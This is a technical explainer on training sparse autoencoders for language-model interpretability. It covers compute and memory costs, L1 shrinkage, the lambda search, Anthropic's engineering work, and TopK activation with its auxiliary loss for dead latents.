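# Efficient sparse autoencoders: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, sparse kernels and sharded dictionaries

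## What a sparse autoencoder is and what one training step costs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to reconstruct the internal state of another neural network, usually a large language model, from a few active hidden units. Each hidden unit, or latent, has a direction, and the SAE's output is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work internally, because many of the learned directions match something a person can name, such as a topic or a tendency to refuse requests.

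SAE dictionaries have become very large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which have a million latents. At these sizes, the arithmetic and memory that a single training step requires start to determine how people design the SAE.

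### Activations and sparse directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that the model's layers modify one after another. The numbers at any point inside the model are its activations. Most large SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. In Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 numbers for each token. These vectors contain much information about the text and the model's computation, but people can't understand them as raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

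Early work tried to interpret single neurons, the hidden units of a model's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. This was difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual explanation, which is superposition. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and keeps them distinct by storing them along directions that are almost at right angles.

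*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) precisely states the underlying assumption that an activation vector is a sum of terms, each of which is a fixed direction multiplied by a number for how strongly the matching concept is present. For example, the vector for a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon would contain terms for tennis, each player, England, a lopsided win, and so on. There are far more possible concepts than dimensions, so ordinary linear algebra cannot recover the terms from the vector. Recovery becomes possible if only a few concepts are present in any one text and the directions are spread out enough that no two sparse combinations produce the same vector. Sparsity therefore makes the decomposition well defined, as well as easier to read.

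Some researchers now doubt that the decomposition is necessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, and argued that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. But larger models need more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to predict almost as well as before. The share fell as models grew, but the number rose, about twentyfold between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3.

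The residual stream is harder to describe in terms of neurons because it is a running sum with no neurons of its own. A neuron-level account has to describe it through what each neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. So the argument for SAEs is less secure than it looked in 2024, though nobody has yet shown that neurons can replace SAEs everywhere.

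### Why the dictionaries are so wide

If concepts outnumber dimensions, the dictionary must be wider than the activation vector. How much wider has to be found by experiment, and so far no dictionary has been wide enough. Mudide and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and estimated that orders of magnitude more features remained to be found. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active latents is held fixed.

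More recent measurements show a trend in the same direction. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B with an average of 32 active latents and a budget of 1.28 billion tokens. The share of variance explained rose from 65.3% with about 16,000 latents to 72.0% with about 128,000, or two to three percentage points per doubling.

Peng and colleagues tested whether widening an SAE preserves its features or rearranges them. They used two embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector) and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in their SAEs of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. This fits their theorem that a growing dictionary learns concepts from most to least common. The theorem assumes that the linear picture is true and that the sparsity is suitable.

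A wider SAE can also perform worse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They found that on attention layer outputs, the 65,000-latent SAE preserved the model's performance less reliably than the 16,000-latent one at the same sparsity. They suspect that the larger dictionary splits stable features into finer, less consistent features.

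### The encoder, the decoder and two measures

Two equations define the SAE. For an activation vector x with d numbers and a dictionary of n latents,

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned vector b_pre, which is near the centre of the data, from the input x and takes the dot product of the result with each of the n rows of the matrix W_enc. Row i is the encoder direction of latent i, so the dot product is large when x − b_pre points along that direction. Adding entry i of b_enc gives the latent's pre-activation. The activation function σ then keeps some pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. In the earliest SAEs for language models, σ was a ReLU, which zeroes only negative values, and an L1 penalty in the training loss pushed most of the others to zero.

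The second line is the decoder. Column i of W_dec is the direction that latent i contributes, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by z_i, plus b_pre. Practitioners commonly rescale the decoder columns to length one after every update. Stevens explains in *Training SAEs* that the values in z would otherwise not be comparable, since a latent with a short column would need a larger activation to have the same effect.

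L0 is the number of nonzero entries in z, that is, the number of latents active on a token. Papers usually report its average over many tokens. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with L0 between 10 and 150.

Reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over tokens. Its raw size depends on the scale of the activations, so most work divides it by the error of a trivial guess. The fraction of variance unexplained is

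FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and E stands for the average over tokens. A value of 0 is a perfect reconstruction and a value of 1 is no better than always answering with the mean. Explained variance is one minus FVU, so the 72.0% above is an FVU of 0.28.

There is a tradeoff between the two measures, because an SAE that can use more latents per token can reconstruct x more accurately. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches d. They also describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate direction for every possible vector but would explain nothing. A low error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing L0 and the dictionary width.

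Distance in activation space also doesn't show whether the lost part mattered to the language model. Researchers check this by replacing x with x̂ while the model runs and recording how much worse its predictions become. How good the result looks depends heavily on the scale. When Gao and colleagues spliced the 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the predictions were as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older scale, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. Scores on that scale run high because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

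### The six computations of a training step

In each training step, the program runs a batch of B activation vectors through the SAE and measures the error between the output and the input. It then computes a gradient for every parameter, which is how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Mudide and colleagues count six major computations per step, two in the forward pass and four for the gradients.

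In the table, X is the batch of activations with one token per row, Z holds the latents' values, and X̂ holds the reconstructions. G, the gradient of the error with respect to X̂, equals X̂ − X times a constant. D is the latent gradient after backpropagation through σ, and it is zero wherever a latent was inactive.

| Computation | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | X − b_pre (B × d) and W_enc (n × d) | Pre-activations (B × n), which σ turns into Z |
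| Decoder forward | Z (B × n) and W_dec (d × n) | Reconstructions X̂ (B × d) |
| Latent gradient | G (B × d) and W_dec (d × n) | Gradient for every latent on every token (B × n), which σ turns into D |
| Decoder gradient | G (B × d) and Z (B × n) | Gradient of W_dec (d × n) |
| Encoder gradient | D (B × n) and X − b_pre (B × d) | Gradient of W_enc (n × d) |
| Pre-bias gradient | D (B × n), W_enc (n × d) and G (B × d) | Gradient of b_pre (d numbers) |

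Every row contains a matrix product over the same three sizes. Each product takes one multiplication and one addition for each combination of a token, a latent and a coordinate of the activation vector. That is 2Bnd operations if the program treats the matrices as dense, meaning that it computes with every entry, including zeros. The gradient of b_enc is only a sum of D over the batch and takes very few operations by comparison.

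The pre-bias row differs from the others because b_pre appears in both equations, so its gradient has two parts. The decoder's part is the sum of G over the batch. The encoder's part is the product of D and W_enc, summed over the batch. A program that follows this formula literally computes the full matrix product and then adds up its rows. Gao and colleagues sum D first and then multiply, which gives the same answer with a tiny fraction of the work.

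### A worked example

The example here uses d = 4,096, n = 1,048,576, B = 4,096 and k = 64, where k is the number of latents active on each token. These values are ordinary for a large SAE today. d is the vector length in Llama-3.1 8B, n is the width of the largest SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, and B is the batch size McDougall and colleagues used. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same B and k with much narrower dictionaries. Memory figures are in GiB (2³⁰ bytes, about 1.07 billion) and assume four-byte (32-bit) numbers.

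| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2nd, plus n + d for the biases | 8.6 billion |
| One dense product | 2Bnd | 35 trillion operations |
| All six as dense products | 12Bnd | 211 trillion operations |
| Pre-activations | 4Bn bytes | 16 GiB |
| Weights | 8nd bytes | 32 GiB |
| Weights, gradients and Adam's two averages | 32nd bytes | 128 GiB |

Divided across the batch, the 211 trillion operations come to about 51 billion per token. A forward pass through Llama-3.1 8B takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token, so a dense training step for this SAE takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model it is meant to explain. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens. A single accelerator (a GPU or TPU chip used for training) that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about two months to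 train the example SAE on that many tokens.

The pre-activations take up a lot of memory. The batch of inputs fills 64 MiB, and the encoder expands it 256-fold, to 4.3 billion numbers. The activation function then keeps 262,144 of them. A dense program stores Z, which is mostly zeros, as another matrix of the same shape, and the latent gradient as a third.

Training an SAE also requires running the language model to produce activations. Repeating this for every SAE is wasteful when a project trains many, so large projects often save the activations to disk. At 16 bits per number, the activations for a billion tokens in the example take about 8 terabytes. For the first Gemma Scope collection, Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes) and used compute equal to about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. Koriagin and colleagues have since shown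 that training repeatedly on the same activations can make the store 8 to 64 times smaller with hardly any loss of quality. The store still has to grow with the dictionary, from 20–40 million distinct activations at 16,000 latents to 160–320 million at 128,000.

### Adam's averages and the trouble with one wide layer

Three quarters of the 128 GiB in the example holds something other than the SAE's weights. One quarter is the gradients, and half belongs to Adam, the optimizer that, by Stevens's account, basically everyone uses for SAEs. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. A gradient from one batch is noisy, and its typical size differs widely between parameters, so Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter:

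m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here g is the parameter's current gradient. The first average, m, smooths out the noise, and the second, v, tracks how large the gradients have been. Apart from a correction in the early steps, Adam moves the parameter by an amount proportional to m / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. So a parameter with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Gao and colleagues set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.999, so m covers roughly the last ten steps and v roughly the last thousand.

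Each average has one entry per parameter and adds 32 GiB. Gao et al. also keep a running average of the weights, which would add another 32 GiB in the example. In more recent projects, McDougall et al. and He et al. set β₁ to 0. This makes m identical to the current gradient, so a program can drop one of the four copies.

Even so, the total is more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, a widely used training GPU. Language models of the same size have the same problem with weights and optimizer state, and the people who train them have good ways of dealing with it, but most of these depend on the model having many layers.

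Llama-3.1 8B has almost as many parameters as the example SAE but spreads them over 32 layers. The widest hidden layer in its MLP blocks has 14,336 units, compared with more than a million in the SAE. Someone training a deep model can save memory by discarding most intermediate values and recomputing them one layer at a time during the backward pass. This saves little memory in an SAE, because a single layer produces nearly all of the intermediate values.

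Depth also makes it easier to divide the work among accelerators. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator computes a few consecutive layers and passes its results on. In fully sharded data parallelism, each accelerator stores a slice of every layer and gathers the rest of a layer just before using it. Gao and colleagues found neither method applicable to SAEs, because SAEs have so few layers. For the same reason, they had little opportunity to overlap communication with computation, as a deep network can by sending one layer's results while computing the next. They had to split the wide layer itself across accelerators.

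Sparsity gives the SAE an advantage over a dense language model, which uses every weight to process every token. In the example SAE, 64 of the 1,048,576 latents are active on each token, or one in 16,384. A whole batch can activate at most 262,144 different latents, so at least three quarters of the dictionary is idle in any given step, and the gradients for those latents' encoder and decoder directions are all zeros. The encoder's forward pass cannot benefit directly from this sparsity, because the active latents aren't known until it has finished.

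The designs that have replaced the early ReLU SAEs have two aims. One is to set sparsity directly, so that a researcher can specify 64 active latents instead of adjusting the L1 coefficient and seeing what L0 results. The other is to avoid computing with zeros. A new activation function achieves only the first, because an SAE with exactly 64 active latents per token still performs 35 trillion operations in its decoder if the program passes Z to a standard dense routine. The second requires different software, which can work with any activation function that leaves few latents active.

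## The L1 penalty and its costs at large scale

Gao and colleagues, who trained ReLU SAEs of the early kind as a baseline, give their loss as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. The norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values, which equals the sum of the activations because no value is negative after a ReLU. The researcher chooses the coefficient λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse.

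Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents, but gradient descent can't minimise it directly. If an activation falls from 0.50 to 0.49, L0 stays the same, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at zero, where L0 jumps. The L1 penalty has a gradient of λ for every active latent, regardless of the activation's size, so it pushes small activations as hard as large ones and can make them exactly zero. A penalty on squared activations would push less as an activation approached zero, leaving many tiny values.

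The Lasso, a 1996 regression method that picks out a few useful inputs, uses the same penalty. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat an L1 SAE as a fast approximation to the Lasso. For a fixed dictionary, the Lasso finds each activation vector's sparse code by solving an optimisation problem, while the SAE's encoder has to predict that code with one matrix product and a ReLU.

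### Shrinkage

The Lasso is also known for making its coefficients too small, and SAEs inherit this problem. Take a latent whose direction doesn't overlap with any other, and let a be the activation that would reconstruct the input best. The latent's share of the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at

z = a − λ/2

If a is less than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. With λ = 0.4, a latent that should have the value 2 gets 1.8, one that should have 0.5 gets 0.3, and one that should have 0.2 or less never activates. Every active latent loses the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share. Raising λ to make the SAE sparser also shrinks the latents that remain active.

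Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this for SAEs and looked for it in Pythia-70m, a small open model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the inputs. They then gave each latent a scaling factor, froze the encoder, and trained the scaling factors and the decoder without the penalty. This cut the reconstruction error by 9% and reversed 24% of the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, that the SAEs had caused.

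The corrections only partly matched the formula. As expected, weak latents needed proportionally larger corrections, but so did frequently active latents, even though the formula doesn't include frequency. The formula also assumes that latents don't interfere with one another, which is only roughly true when a dictionary has more directions than dimensions.

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) split the encoder into a part that decides which latents are active and a part that estimates their values, and applied the L1 penalty only to the first. These gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary L1 SAEs for comparable fidelity, but each training step took 50% more compute because the decoder had to run twice. Correcting only the activation sizes in an ordinary L1 SAE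 closed just a small part of the gap, which suggests that the penalty had also led to worse encoder and decoder directions.

### The decoder's length

If the decoder's columns can have any length, training can reduce the L1 penalty without switching off any latents. Halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its column halves its contribution to the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this across all latents can bring the penalty close to zero.

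The usual rescaling of columns to length one, which Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* and Gao and colleagues both used, closes the loophole but interacts badly with Adam. Any part of the gradient that points along a column changes only its length. The rescaling undoes this change, but Adam has already included that part of the gradient in its running averages. Gao and colleagues therefore remove this part of the gradient.

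In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the company's interpretability team described a different solution. They let the columns have any length and put the length into the penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖W_dec,i‖

Here W_dec,i is column i of the decoder. Halving zᵢ and doubling the column now leaves the penalty unchanged. The team considered this the most important change to their recipe since 2023. After training, they divide each column by its length and multiply the latent's encoder direction and bias by that length. The resulting SAE has decoder columns of length one and gives the same reconstructions.

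### The search for λ

λ is a price per unit of activation, and the number of latents worth that price depends on the data, the dictionary width and the length of training. Anthropic's April update shows how loose the connection is. The team trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on small transformers, after rescaling the activations so that the same λ would mean the same thing in models of different sizes. The table gives the L0 that resulted.

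| Activations | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, one-layer model | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| MLP, layer 2 of a four-layer model | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
| Residual stream, layer 2 of a four-layer model | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

At λ = 5, L0 ranges from 33 to 70. Raising λ from 2 to 10 divides L0 by five in the first row and by ten in the second. Even with λ fixed, training for twice as long with half as many latents in some cases lowered L0 by 30% while changing the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1%. So a λ tuned on a small SAE won't reliably give the same L0 on a large one.

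Reaching an L0 of 64 therefore takes several runs. The SAE in the worked example takes about two months to train on one accelerator, so trying five values of λ would take about ten months.

Gao and colleagues published the settings they searched for their ReLU baseline on GPT-2 small, a model with only 124 million parameters:

| Setting | Values tried | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004 | 4 |
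| λ | 0.0017, 0.0031, 0.005, 0.01, 0.017 | 5 |
| Steps between resamplings | 12,500 and 25,000 | 2 |

Resampling gives dead latents new weights so that they have another chance to learn. The full grid has 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 combinations. Each run made eight passes through 6.4 billion tokens, about 51 billion in total, which is more than the 40 billion used for the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. Forty such runs would process about 2 trillion tokens. The paper lists the values but doesn't state that every combination was trained, so the actual total may be lower.

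Some of this work would be necessary with any design, because plotting error against L0 requires runs at several levels of sparsity, and a sweep over λ provides them. The sweep is wasteful when the goal is one particular L0. Even after the sweep, Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between runs to compare the designs at an L0 of 128. Gated SAEs have the same problem because they also have a λ, and Gao and colleagues searched five values of it at three learning rates.

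### The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the L1 method to train much larger dictionaries. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so the SAE takes less compute to train and run.

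At this size, Templeton and colleagues kept λ at 5 and searched over other settings. They used smaller runs to fit scaling laws, which are curves that predict how the loss falls as compute grows. The compute for an SAE is proportional to its width multiplied by the number of training steps, and they used the curves to work out how to divide a budget between the two. The best width grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps did. They used these results to choose the number of steps for the largest SAE, then tried a narrow range of learning rates.

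The method can't be used to choose λ, because λ is part of the loss it minimises, and losses with different values of λ aren't comparable. Templeton and colleagues had found that a low loss at λ = 5 tended to accompany interpretable features, but they had little confidence that this was the best measure. They also had to accept whatever L0 training produced. All three SAEs averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance.

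| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

From the second SAE to the third, the width grew eightfold, but the number of live latents grew only a little more than fourfold. A dense program does the same arithmetic for a dead latent as for a live one, so by the end of the largest run nearly two thirds of the arithmetic was for latents that contributed nothing. The true waste may be slightly smaller, because Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, and a working latent for a very rare concept could be inactive on that sample.

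With a ReLU, a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token receives no gradient and can't recover, and the L1 penalty pushes latents towards that state. But L1 doesn't have to leave most of a dictionary dead. Anthropic's April update reported less than 1% dead latents at the end of training, and Gao and colleagues' L1 baselines had about as few as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. The 65% probably has more to do with the difficulty of training such a wide dictionary than with the penalty alone.

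Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with their methods would take much more compute than training the model had taken. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

### Anthropic's engineering and later recipes

Training the largest SAEs also required engineering that had little to do with L1. Adly Templeton implemented tensor sharding so that several accelerators could share one SAE. Anthropic's team also shuffled the activations, because those from the same text resemble one another and an SAE that receives them in their original order can learn patterns that come only from the order. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how the team did this.

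At first, the team split the shuffled output among many jobs, and every job had to read the whole dataset to find its share. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the dataset held 100 billion activation vectors of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes, and shuffling took days. In the replacement method, each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together contain the first hundredth of the final order, though this hundredth still needs shuffling. One pass turns a large shuffle into 100 shuffles that are each 100 times smaller, and the team repeats the process until each piece fits in memory. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes, two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for a petabyte.

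Wide dictionaries also make it harder to show people what the latents respond to. The team searched 100 million tokens for examples that activate each of millions of latents. They split the search into jobs, each covering one slice of the text and one slice of the latents. Each job recorded the strongest activations and a random sample of others, and a second pass merged the results.

The team also changed its training recipe, and by April 2024 it had stopped resampling dead latents. It initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first detected the direction it wrote, and raised λ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training. In June 2024 it reported in *Circuits Updates* that gated and TopK SAEs both reconstructed activations clearly better than L1 SAEs at a given L0. By January 2025 it had replaced the ReLU with JumpReLU and the L1 penalty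 with a tanh penalty, which levels off as activations grow and so barely shrinks the large ones.

The team had tried a tanh penalty before. Templeton and colleagues reported that it improved the usual measures but made features less interpretable, for reasons they didn't understand. The June 2024 comparison cast some doubt on that conclusion. One of the worrying signs with tanh had been that many latents were active unusually often. TopK SAEs also had many such latents, and at low L0 they were interpretable.

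### What L1 makes easy

A ReLU compares each latent's pre-activation with zero separately, so it requires no sorting or ranking. This is especially convenient when the dictionary is split across several accelerators. Each one can apply the ReLU to its own latents and compute its part of the penalty independently. The accelerators still have to add up their contributions to the reconstruction, but they don't need to communicate to determine which latents are active. For TopK, Gao and colleagues had to add an exchange between accelerators to do this. In a trained L1 SAE, a single latent can also be monitored with one dot product, without computing the others.

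However, L1 SAEs are poorly suited to sparse kernels early in training. In Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, the encoder starts with random directions and zero biases, so about half of all pre-activations are positive. λ also starts at zero, so there is initially no sparsity penalty to reduce them. An SAE with a million latents therefore begins with about 500,000 active on each token, and kernels that skip inactive latents save little computation until the penalty has made most latents inactive.

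L1 also works with ordinary gradients, whereas a learned threshold needs an approximate one. Chaudhry and colleagues want to keep this advantage while removing the drawbacks. Their penalty is

λ₁ Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ zᵢ²

The weight wᵢ is small for latents with a high average activation, so the penalty shrinks them less, and large for latents that are rarely active. With the squared term, the best code changes more smoothly as the input changes, which should make it easier for a one-layer encoder to predict.

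On synthetic data with 1,024 strongly overlapping directions in 256 dimensions, about 41% of this SAE's latents died, compared with more than 95% for TopK at typical sparsity levels. The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every model without the auxiliary loss that large TopK SAEs normally use to prevent dead latents. The squared term in their method also reintroduces some shrinkage, although they describe the method as eliminating it. Repeating the one-latent calculation with their loss, which halves the squared error, gives z = (a − λ₁w)/(1 + 2λ₂). Even with w close to zero, every activation is too small by a factor of 1 + 2λ₂.

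## Selecting a fixed number of latents with TopK and BatchTopK

TopK controls sparsity through the activation function instead of the loss. The researcher chooses k, and for each token the SAE keeps the k latents with the largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss needs no sparsity penalty, so there is no λ to tune.

### How TopK works

A training step does the following for each token:

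1. The encoder computes all n pre-activations.
2. The activation function finds the k largest, leaves their values unchanged and replaces the rest with zeros.
3. The decoder adds up the directions of the k remaining latents, each scaled by its value, and adds b_pre.
4. The program computes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², which is the whole loss.
5. In the backward pass, the gradient flows through the k kept latents unchanged and stops at the others.

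The latent gradient D therefore has k nonzero entries in each row. A latent outside the top k gets no update from that token, even if it was close to being selected.

The choice of latents has no gradient, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the same k latents on top. While the selection stays fixed, the output is a linear function of the input. Training changes the selection only indirectly, by raising or lowering pre-activations until an unselected latent overtakes a selected one. TopK is equivalent to applying a threshold set for each token just below its kth largest pre-activation.

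Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, which sets any negative values among the k largest to zero. This makes almost no difference at ordinary values of k, because the k largest of many thousands of pre-activations are nearly always positive. It can matter when k is very large. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) trained a TopK SAE with k = 640 on a small model, Pythia-160M, and often found fewer than 640 latents active.

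### The 2013 version

The idea predates its use on language models. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained small autoencoders on images of toys and handwritten digits, using the same matrix for the encoder and decoder. Other methods of the time combined penalties, special activation functions and random sampling, and some didn't guarantee a sparse code for every input. Makhzani and Frey wanted to see what sparsity could do alone, so their network's only nonlinearity was selecting the k largest units.

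Classical sparse coding searches for the best few directions for each input separately, which is slow. TopK replaces the search with one matrix product and a selection. Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which this shortcut finds the right latents. Suppose that x is an exact sum of k dictionary directions of length one, with positive coefficients ranging from z₁, the largest, down to z_k, the smallest. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, measured as the absolute value of their dot product. Selection then picks the right k latents if

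kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

The right-hand side is at most one half. In the worked example, any set of about a million directions in 4,096 dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least about 1/64. With k = 64, the left-hand side is then at least about 1, so the condition can't hold. TopK can still work well, because the condition assumes the worst case, in which all the overlaps push in the most harmful direction at once. But nothing guarantees that a large TopK SAE selects the best k latents.

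Makhzani and Frey also encountered dead units. When k was small, a few units were selected early, received all the gradients and kept being selected. To prevent this, they started with a large k and lowered it during the first half of training, for example from 100 to 15.

### Direct control of L0 is separate from efficiency

Gao and colleagues gave four reasons for using TopK on language models. It removes the L1 penalty and the resulting shrinkage, and it lets researchers set L0 directly. It also reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0. Finally, it sets weak activations to zero, which made randomly chosen examples of a latent's activity more consistent in meaning.

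None of these reasons reduces the compute needed for a training step, and the selection adds computation that a ReLU SAE doesn't need. Direct control saves compute by reducing the number of runs, because a researcher who wants an L0 of 64 can set k to 64 and train once. Other settings still need tuning. Gao and colleagues searched over learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated to large ones, and found that the highest workable rate fell in proportion to 1/√n. The researcher also has to choose k, and a poor choice can damage the features, as a later section explains.

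With exactly k active latents per token, a program can store Z as a table with B rows and k columns, where each cell holds a latent's index and value. This compact format allows more efficient computation. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) uses two B-by-k arrays, one for the indices and one for the values.

In the worked example, the table has 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 cells. With four bytes for each index and four for each value, it takes 2 MiB, compared with 16 GiB for the dense matrix. Its size is fixed before training starts, so the program can reserve the memory once and do the same amount of work for every token. A ReLU SAE with an average L0 of 64 might have 10 active latents on one token and 300 on the next, and far more on both early in training. The program would then have to count the active latents first or reserve memory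 for the worst case. The table saves nothing unless the software uses it, and a later section describes kernels that do.

### Comparisons with other activation functions

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, gated SAEs and ProLU, an activation function that sets values below a learned positive threshold to zero. With 32,768 latents and at the same L0, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU, and about the same error as gated SAEs. At an L0 of 128, the error fell faster for TopK than for ReLU as the dictionary grew, so TopK's advantage over ReLU was larger for wider SAEs.

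TopK's advantage was larger when Gao and colleagues spliced the reconstructions into the language model. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK disturbed the model's predictions less than the other designs did at the same L0. This held even when the SAEs had the same reconstruction error, which suggests that TopK's errors fell more often on parts of the activation that GPT-2 small doesn't use. They saw the same pattern on GPT-4 but were less confident about those runs.

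They then tested whether shrinkage explained the difference. For each token, they recorded which latents the trained encoder activated. They kept this set and the decoder fixed, and searched for the nonnegative activation values that best reconstructed the input. If an SAE shrinks its activations, these values should be larger than the encoder's.

In the ReLU SAEs, the corrected values were larger on average than the originals. In the TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and raised values about as often as they lowered them, so there was no sign of shrinkage. Both kinds of SAE reconstructed the input noticeably better with the corrected values. Even the TopK SAEs improved because an encoder that computes each latent with a separate dot product can't fully account for overlaps between the active directions.

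The corrections closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The ReLU SAEs must therefore also have had worse decoder directions or selected latents less well, much as Rajamanoharan and colleagues had concluded.

### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

TopK makes it easy for latents to die. A latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient, so its directions don't change while the selected latents improve. Gao and colleagues found that, without any remedy, up to 90% of latents were dead in an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. They count a latent as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens, which is about 2,400 steps at the worked example's batch size of 4,096, or 76 steps at the 131,072 they mostly used.

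Two changes removed most of the problem. The first is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Anthropic's team did at about the same time. The second is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn. After the normal reconstruction, the program computes what is missing:

e = x − x̂

It then selects the k_aux dead latents with the largest pre-activations and uses only them to build a reconstruction ê of the missing part. The total loss is

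L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is usually 1/32. A dead latent that points towards something the live latents miss now receives a gradient in that direction, and it can grow until it wins a place in the top k. Live latents don't take part in ê, so they can't crowd it out.

Gao and colleagues set k_aux to a power of two near half the length of the activation vector. This gives 512 for GPT-2 small and would give 2,048 in the worked example, 32 times as many latents as the main reconstruction uses there. The auxiliary loss still adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses the pre-activations, and computing those takes most of the compute once the program handles the other products sparsely. At very large scale, the auxiliary loss was occasionally an invalid number, and they set it to zero in those steps to keep the run from collapsing.

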